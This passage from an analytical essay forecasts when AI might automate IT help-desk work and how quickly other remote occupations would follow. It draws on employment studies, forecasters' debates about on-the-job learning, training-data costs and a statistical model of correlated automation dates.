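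Other research contradicts the Danish result. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. However, the study identified adopters from job advertisements for workers with AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements reflect actual use.

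The most recent evidence is from Dominski, Boes and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2026), which uses the official US household survey up to June 2026. It rates each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at successive stages from before chatbots to today's agents, and compares the rise in exposure with changes in employment since early 2023. Total employment did not change detectably, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points of additional exposure on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The fall was only 3 to 5% for periods ending in 2025.

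Unemployment did not rise among young people who had already worked in these occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners but did not lay many people off. The fall was concentrated among those without a degree, and most of it came from office and customer service work, with little from technical occupations.

IT support falls between these groups. Official statistics class it as a computer occupation, but tier 1 work resembles customer service and often needs no degree, so the same decline could be happening there undetected. The household survey covers about 60,000 households a month. Assuming one worker in each, it would include only about 320 computer support specialists. If a quarter of them are under 30, that leaves about 80 people, too few to detect an 8% fall reliably.

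| Study | Sees which employers use AI | Data run to | Result for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | No | 2025 | 13% relative fall, ages 22–25 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Yes, from a survey | December 2024 | Fall, but no faster where employers encourage chatbots |
| Dominski and colleagues | No | June 2026 | About 8% fewer under 30 per 12 points of exposure |

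### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Factors other than AI could explain these declines. Employers hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, then faced the sharpest rise in interest rates in decades. The technology industry began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Dominski and colleagues cite research showing that jobs exposed to AI had started to weaken earlier that year. A company that had hired too many support technicians during the boom would have stopped hiring beginners even without AI.

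Dominski and colleagues ran the same comparison for 2017 to 2022 and found no such fall among young workers. This makes a long-running trend an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out a shock that began in 2022. They also tested whether remote work was responsible. Adjusting for changes in each occupation's share of remote work made almost no difference, but also adjusting for the level of remote work cut the estimated decline by up to half. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

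Even this test is hard to interpret, because remote work and AI are connected. Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that firms pushed into more remote hiring during the pandemic later advertised more jobs involving generative AI, because remote work had led them to invest in online systems and technical staff. Removing the effect of remote work may therefore also remove some of AI's effect.

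Offshoring is especially relevant to help desks, and a job lost to Bengaluru would look the same in US employment data as one lost to an AI agent. The work may increasingly go to outsourcing companies that use AI agents themselves. According to Business Today's *Your next colleague could be an AI agent*, an executive at the Indian outsourcing company Tech Mahindra says its AI agents now do first-level IT troubleshooting, and clients of such companies expect the savings as discounts.

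Spending records avoid part of this problem, because they show payments to people and to AI companies side by side. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, to follow firms that had paid freelancers through online marketplaces before ChatGPT. Three years later, more than half of them spent nothing on these marketplaces. For each dollar that the firms that had relied on them most stopped spending on freelancers, they spent only three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. But those firms' spending was already unusual before ChatGPT, and the three cents exclude the cost of staff who set up and check the AI. Freelance projects are also easy to drop one at a time, which makes them more like contract IT labour than a company's own help desk.

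### Slow adoption or insufficient ability

Most help desks still employ about as many people as before, which both those who expect slow change and those who think AI still lacks important abilities can explain. The employment studies give little reason to prefer either explanation. The Danish data end in December 2024, before agents were widely used at work, and the US studies measure what AI could do rather than what employers let it do. The evidence also counts little against Kokotajlo's view, since he doesn't predict early change at help desks.

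Gartner's two staffing surveys suggest that slow adoption has limited staff cuts more than AI's ability has. If ability had been the main limit, AI's rapid progress in 2026 should have led more service departments to cut staff, and it didn't. Gartner's Eric Keller likewise blames disappointing results less on the technology than on companies misjudging what customers wanted. But a customer service department might keep the same system for years, so the AI agent it used in August 2026 may have been no better than the one it used in 2025.

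Palo Alto Networks is better evidence of a limit on AI's ability. The company wanted to automate, redesigned its procedures and had good reason to report success, but it still sent troubleshooting to people. That fits Erdil's view of AI's limits. However, this is one company's account from November 2025, and it doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the faults or lacked permission to fix them.

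The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to record why the AI agent passed on each ticket: it tried and failed, it lacked permission, it found no usable record, or the employee asked for a person. If most tickets were passed on because the agent failed, help desks would need better AI to automate more of them, but if the main cause was missing permissions or records, managers would need to supply those.

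Model upgrades offer another test of what limits AI at help desks. When a vendor moves all its customers to a new model on the same day, nothing else about their help desks changes. If the share of tickets that stay resolved a month later jumped, the old model's ability would have been the limit. If the share didn't change, the limit would lie in permissions, records or rules.

Neither test would show how much labour AI saves. To measure that, researchers would need the hours worked at each support tier, including by contractors abroad, before and after each company introduced an AI agent. They could compare these companies with ones that introduced agents later, which would remove the effects of interest rates and over-hiring as long as these affected both groups alike. Vendors of ticketing software already store much of this information for their customers and could publish it without naming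 them.

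## How long the rest of remote work would take to follow IT support

Suppose AI becomes able to do all the remote work of a support technician. Bookkeepers, translators, sales staff and lawyers also do most of their work at a computer. AI might be able to do all their jobs within months, or some of them might take another decade. The delay depends mainly on whether AI can learn unfamiliar work as a new employee does or developers have to train it for each job.

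### Published dates for single jobs

No published forecast appears to date IT support separately from the rest of remote work. Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts in 2025 but did not date any individual occupation. Predictions about IT support tend to omit when the whole job might disappear. For instance, NBC Miami reported in late 2024 that there would be fewer support workers but that the role was more likely to evolve than disappear.

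In August 2023 the economist Nick Bloom, who studies remote work, said that call centres, data entry and payroll were at real risk of replacement by AI within three to five years (2026 to 2028), according to Fortune (2023). He thought hybrid workers, who do part of their job in person, were almost certainly safe for now. Technicians who only answer the phone resemble Bloom's call-centre workers, while those who also carry laptops around a building resemble his hybrid workers. But Bloom gave no date for more skilled remote jobs, and saying a job is at risk is a weaker claim than saying AI could do all of it.

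In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prepare taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance of being able to learn white-collar work on the job as well as people do by 2032. That puts four years between one fairly routine remote job and the ability that would let AI do most of the others. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. If his date for taxes has not changed, the gap is now two years.

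The Epoch AI staff member who tested AI on three work tasks estimated an even chance that the last of them would be automatable by early 2029. The staff member expected to keep their own job for "a handful more years" after AI could do large parts of it, but warned that these dates are weak evidence about other people's jobs.

### One system that learns any job

AI companies sell much the same general model to every kind of employer. If that model could learn a company's ways on the job, it could work on a help desk or in an accounts department, and nobody would have to build a separate AI bookkeeper. The accounts manager would give the model a login and some old files, correct its mistakes for a few weeks, and then leave it to work.

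AI companies now pay suppliers to build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) points out in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't practice every program they might ever use. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this practice pointless, or AI as general as a person was not close. A third possibility is that practice alone automates many large occupations and leaves the rest for later.

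Improvements in AI often spread well beyond the task they were made for. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models first succeeded at school mathematics and simple programs, and the same models then became useful in many other fields. Patel expects automated AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-6.

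Kokotajlo expects something similar. In his November debate with Erdil, hosted by Patel, he said that AI's weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, would "melt away" fairly soon after AI companies automated their research, leaving systems that learn quickly from all sorts of experience. If so, most remote jobs would become automatable within perhaps a year or two of IT support. That range is an inference, because Kokotajlo does not give separate dates for IT support and other remote jobs.

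Even Erdil, who expects a much longer wait, told Barnett that an AI able to do everything a researcher does would not be far from doing all remote work. His reason was that a researcher has to keep track of a long project and decide what to do next. A support technician needs these abilities too, though more often over days than years.

How long the rest of remote work takes to follow may therefore depend more on how AI takes over the help desk than on when. If AI fills the role as a flexible substitute for a human worker, it will have shown that it can learn a new workplace, handle faults it has never seen and notice when a record is wrong, which is much the same as what most office jobs need. If a vendor instead automates the help desk by training a model on millions of tickets and having engineers connect it to each customer's systems, the vendor will have learned little about automating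 payroll or contract law.

### Jobs that need their own training data

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes how much separate effort it takes to train AI on each skill. Firms that supply training data advertise for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who can write realistic securities filings, and consultants who can draft market research. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

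Developers pay for this training once and can then use the model in billions of conversations, so the expense is easy to justify for a large occupation. As an invented example, suppose training one skill takes 300 experts 500 hours each at $100 an hour, or $15 million, and an occupation needs 20 such skills. The total of $300 million is less than 1% of what US employers pay user support specialists each year, but almost a full year's wages for an occupation of 5,000 people who earn $70,000 each. By this reasoning, large occupations such as IT support would be automated early, and many small ones would follow over a long period. Skills that many jobs share, such as tidying a Word document, would shorten that period.

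Money can't solve every training problem. Reinforcement learning works best when thousands of copies of a model attempt the same task from the same starting point. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, calls this an underrated reason computer use lagged behind coding. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers have therefore had to build imitations of programs such as Gmail and Slack by hand, though Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to become good enough at coding to build them itself.

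Patel's examples of work that is hard to practise include winning court cases, building a business and helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can build a simulation of a jury or an electorate that is good enough to practise on. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

IT support is on the easier side of this divide because a developer can set up a pretend company with a directory, a payroll folder and a VPN, break something, and reset everything after each attempt. *FaulT-Bench* already does this with simulated networks. The remote jobs of trial lawyers, senior negotiators and people who win large contracts would probably take longest, because every case is different and the other side responds. This ordering is an inference from Patel's argument.

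### How well AI learns unfamiliar work

Both sides accept that models know far more than any person. They disagree about how well a model that has learned one kind of task can do another, and about how many examples it needs.

The participants in Habryka's 2023 dialogue already saw how well AI could transfer skills to new tasks as a central question. Cotra said that models were bad at in-context learning (learning from examples in the conversation without further training) and weren't improving much. Kokotajlo replied that GPT-4 was far better at it than GPT-3. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected transfer to improve greatly within a few years. This was a main reason Erdil doubted that AI would soon speed up the economy, but Cotra thought direct training would get around the problem for AI research. All three said they would move their forecasts much earlier if an AI trained on one genre of video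 game quickly learned another.

By 2025 the evidence still allowed both readings. Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with no human examples, had also looked like the beginnings of general intelligence, until people applied the same method to mathematics and got little from it. Erdil told Barnett that an OpenAI model had solved a hard problem set by the mathematician Daniel Litt because it could recall obscure results that few people would know, though it was not very good at proving the individual steps. He concluded that models were good at combining what they had learned. But he had never seen one propose an interesting new mathematical definition, so their skill at solving problems had not carried over to coming up with new ideas.

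Barnett accepted most of these examples but was more struck by ordinary conversation with AI. Before language models existed, he would not have expected AI to follow a long, unusual argument that did not appear in its training data. He also suggested that developers could build better agents by recording people at work, training a model on the recordings until it occasionally succeeded, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of records of AI carrying out plans would largely fix models' weakness at such work, but nobody had those records or knew what they would cost to produce.

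The mathematical examples are dated because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Toby Ord, who still sees very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields of mathematics.

Since mid-2025, much of the argument has been about continual learning, which means learning from each new experience without losing existing knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is hard for models. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on something new changes the same numbers and can erase old knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids this partly by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another region changes slowly. Developers adjust a model's weights in large batches before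 release, so telling a model in a chat that it did well teaches it nothing permanent.

An AI agent could instead keep what it learns in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. New employees may need six months before they are worth more than they cost, and some researchers hope that six months of experience will eventually fit in the window. Patel has two objections. The first is that models may do worse with long contexts if developers trained them on short ones, as Dario Amodei once told him, which suggests that even transfer from short contexts to long ones is imperfect. The second is that whatever the agent learns stays with one customer, so a model that had spent a year on a thousand help desks would bring none of that experience to work in accounts departments.

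Some people inside AI companies have predicted quick progress on continual learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

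The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles is a good sign for transfer, but the puzzles are short and don't require months of accumulated knowledge. Patel's experience as an employer is less encouraging. In June 2025 he said he still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, because a model could do the task but couldn't learn his preferences over time (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). In November 2026 he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor, and he still counted how quickly people master new video games among the main ways they differ from AI.

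Patel's complaint is one person's anecdote, but his change of mind is informative. He now expects a short wait, even though AI can't yet learn on the job, because he expects automated researchers to solve that problem. Erdil doubts that automated research will soon set off such rapid progress, so he has less reason to count on it for a solution.

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, more than better model designs did, which seems to favour the long gap. But the data improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which they could do without being experts in any other occupation. If the same held for job skills, automated AI researchers could supply the data for every occupation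 at once. The study doesn't show that it does, because lawyers and consultants write training examples for a later stage.

An employer could test whether an AI agent learns on the job by keeping the same model on its help desk for six months and comparing the share of tickets that employees reopen in the first and last months. A new technician's share would normally fall. If the agent's share fell as fast, and fell again when the company moved the agent to the accounts department, a short gap between automating IT support and the rest of remote work would become much more likely.

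### Fifty occupations

How long the rest of remote work would take to follow IT support depends heavily on whether occupations advance together, as an invented example shows. In it, each of 50 remote occupations is expected to become automatable in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so each occupation has about a two-in-three chance of becoming automatable between 2 and 8 years from now.

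If the dates are independent, progress in bookkeeping reveals nothing about translation. The last occupation's date is then the largest of 50 separate draws, which on average is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. That gives 5 + 2.25 × 3, or about 12 years. If the dates are perfectly correlated, all 50 occupations become automatable on the same day and the gap is zero, although nobody knows when that day will be. For a correlation of ρ between each pair of occupations, the expected date of the last one is

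5 + 2.25 × 3 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between occupations | 45 of the 50 automatable after | All 50 automatable after | Wait from an average occupation to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.6 years | 11.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 7.6 years | 9.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.8 | 6.6 years | 8.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 (perfect) | 5 years | 5 years | 0 |

The table also quantifies Besiroglu's distinction between doing "literally everything" and doing most things. If the dates are independent, automating all 50 occupations takes three years longer than automating the first 45. Those last five matter little to an employer with a help desk and an accounts department.

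The bell curve probably makes the wait too short, because AI can't become able to do a job before today but could take far longer than forecast. Patel describes his forecast as log-normal, which has a longer tail of late dates. With a log-normal distribution of the same average and standard deviation, the last of 50 independent occupations takes about 15 years. Real occupations also have different average dates, and IT support's is probably earlier than most, which would add to its lead.

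METR's 2025 figures offer a hint of how AI progress on different kinds of work is related. Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding, but both were doubling about twice a year. Computer use was therefore 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach coding's level about three years late at two doublings a year, or less than two years late at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Faster progress shortens the gap in years even if the number of doublings between them stays the same, so anyone who expects AI research to speed up sharply should also expect a shorter gap. These figures cover only work that tests can score, and other work, such as a trial lawyer's, might not follow the same trend.

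### Shifting bottlenecks

The same arithmetic applies within a single job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each expected to become automatable in 3 years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the dates are independent. The last task is then expected to become automatable in about 5.3 years. A forecaster who treats the job as just one of those tasks will predict 3 years, which is more than two years too early.

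A writer at Epoch AI likewise warns that forecasts reducing a job to one task tend to predict automation too early, because another task then becomes the bottleneck. Answering routine questions is only the most visible part of help desk work, and technicians still deal with faults, missing permissions and suspicious callers. Someone who thought the job was mainly answering questions would have expected chatbots to automate it already.

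Experts have made this mistake about AI in general. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. Erdil cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun's questions about what happens when someone moves one object that is resting on another. Models got steadily better at answering them, but the large economic effects that human-level common sense should bring did not follow.

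This error probably affects forecasts for all remote work more than forecasts for IT support. AI researchers deal with help desks and know roughly what technicians do. Few of them could list what a customs broker or a pension administrator does, so they are more likely to overlook the tasks that would delay the automation of those jobs.

Epoch AI's writer, however, expects AI to overcome all of these limits eventually, including those in the writer's own job. General improvements can also weaken several limits at once, including ones nobody has noticed yet. For example, GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, although Patel calls it a narrow intelligence.

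AI doesn't need to be free of weaknesses either. Erdil thinks current models' weaknesses are of a more serious kind, but agrees that a person who is bad at certain things can still be very useful at work. Employers can rearrange jobs around the tasks AI can't do. If AI could do all of a bookkeeper's work except persuade a stubborn supplier to correct an invoice, one person could make those calls for twenty companies. Bookkeeping would then employ far fewer people, even though it could not yet be fully automated.
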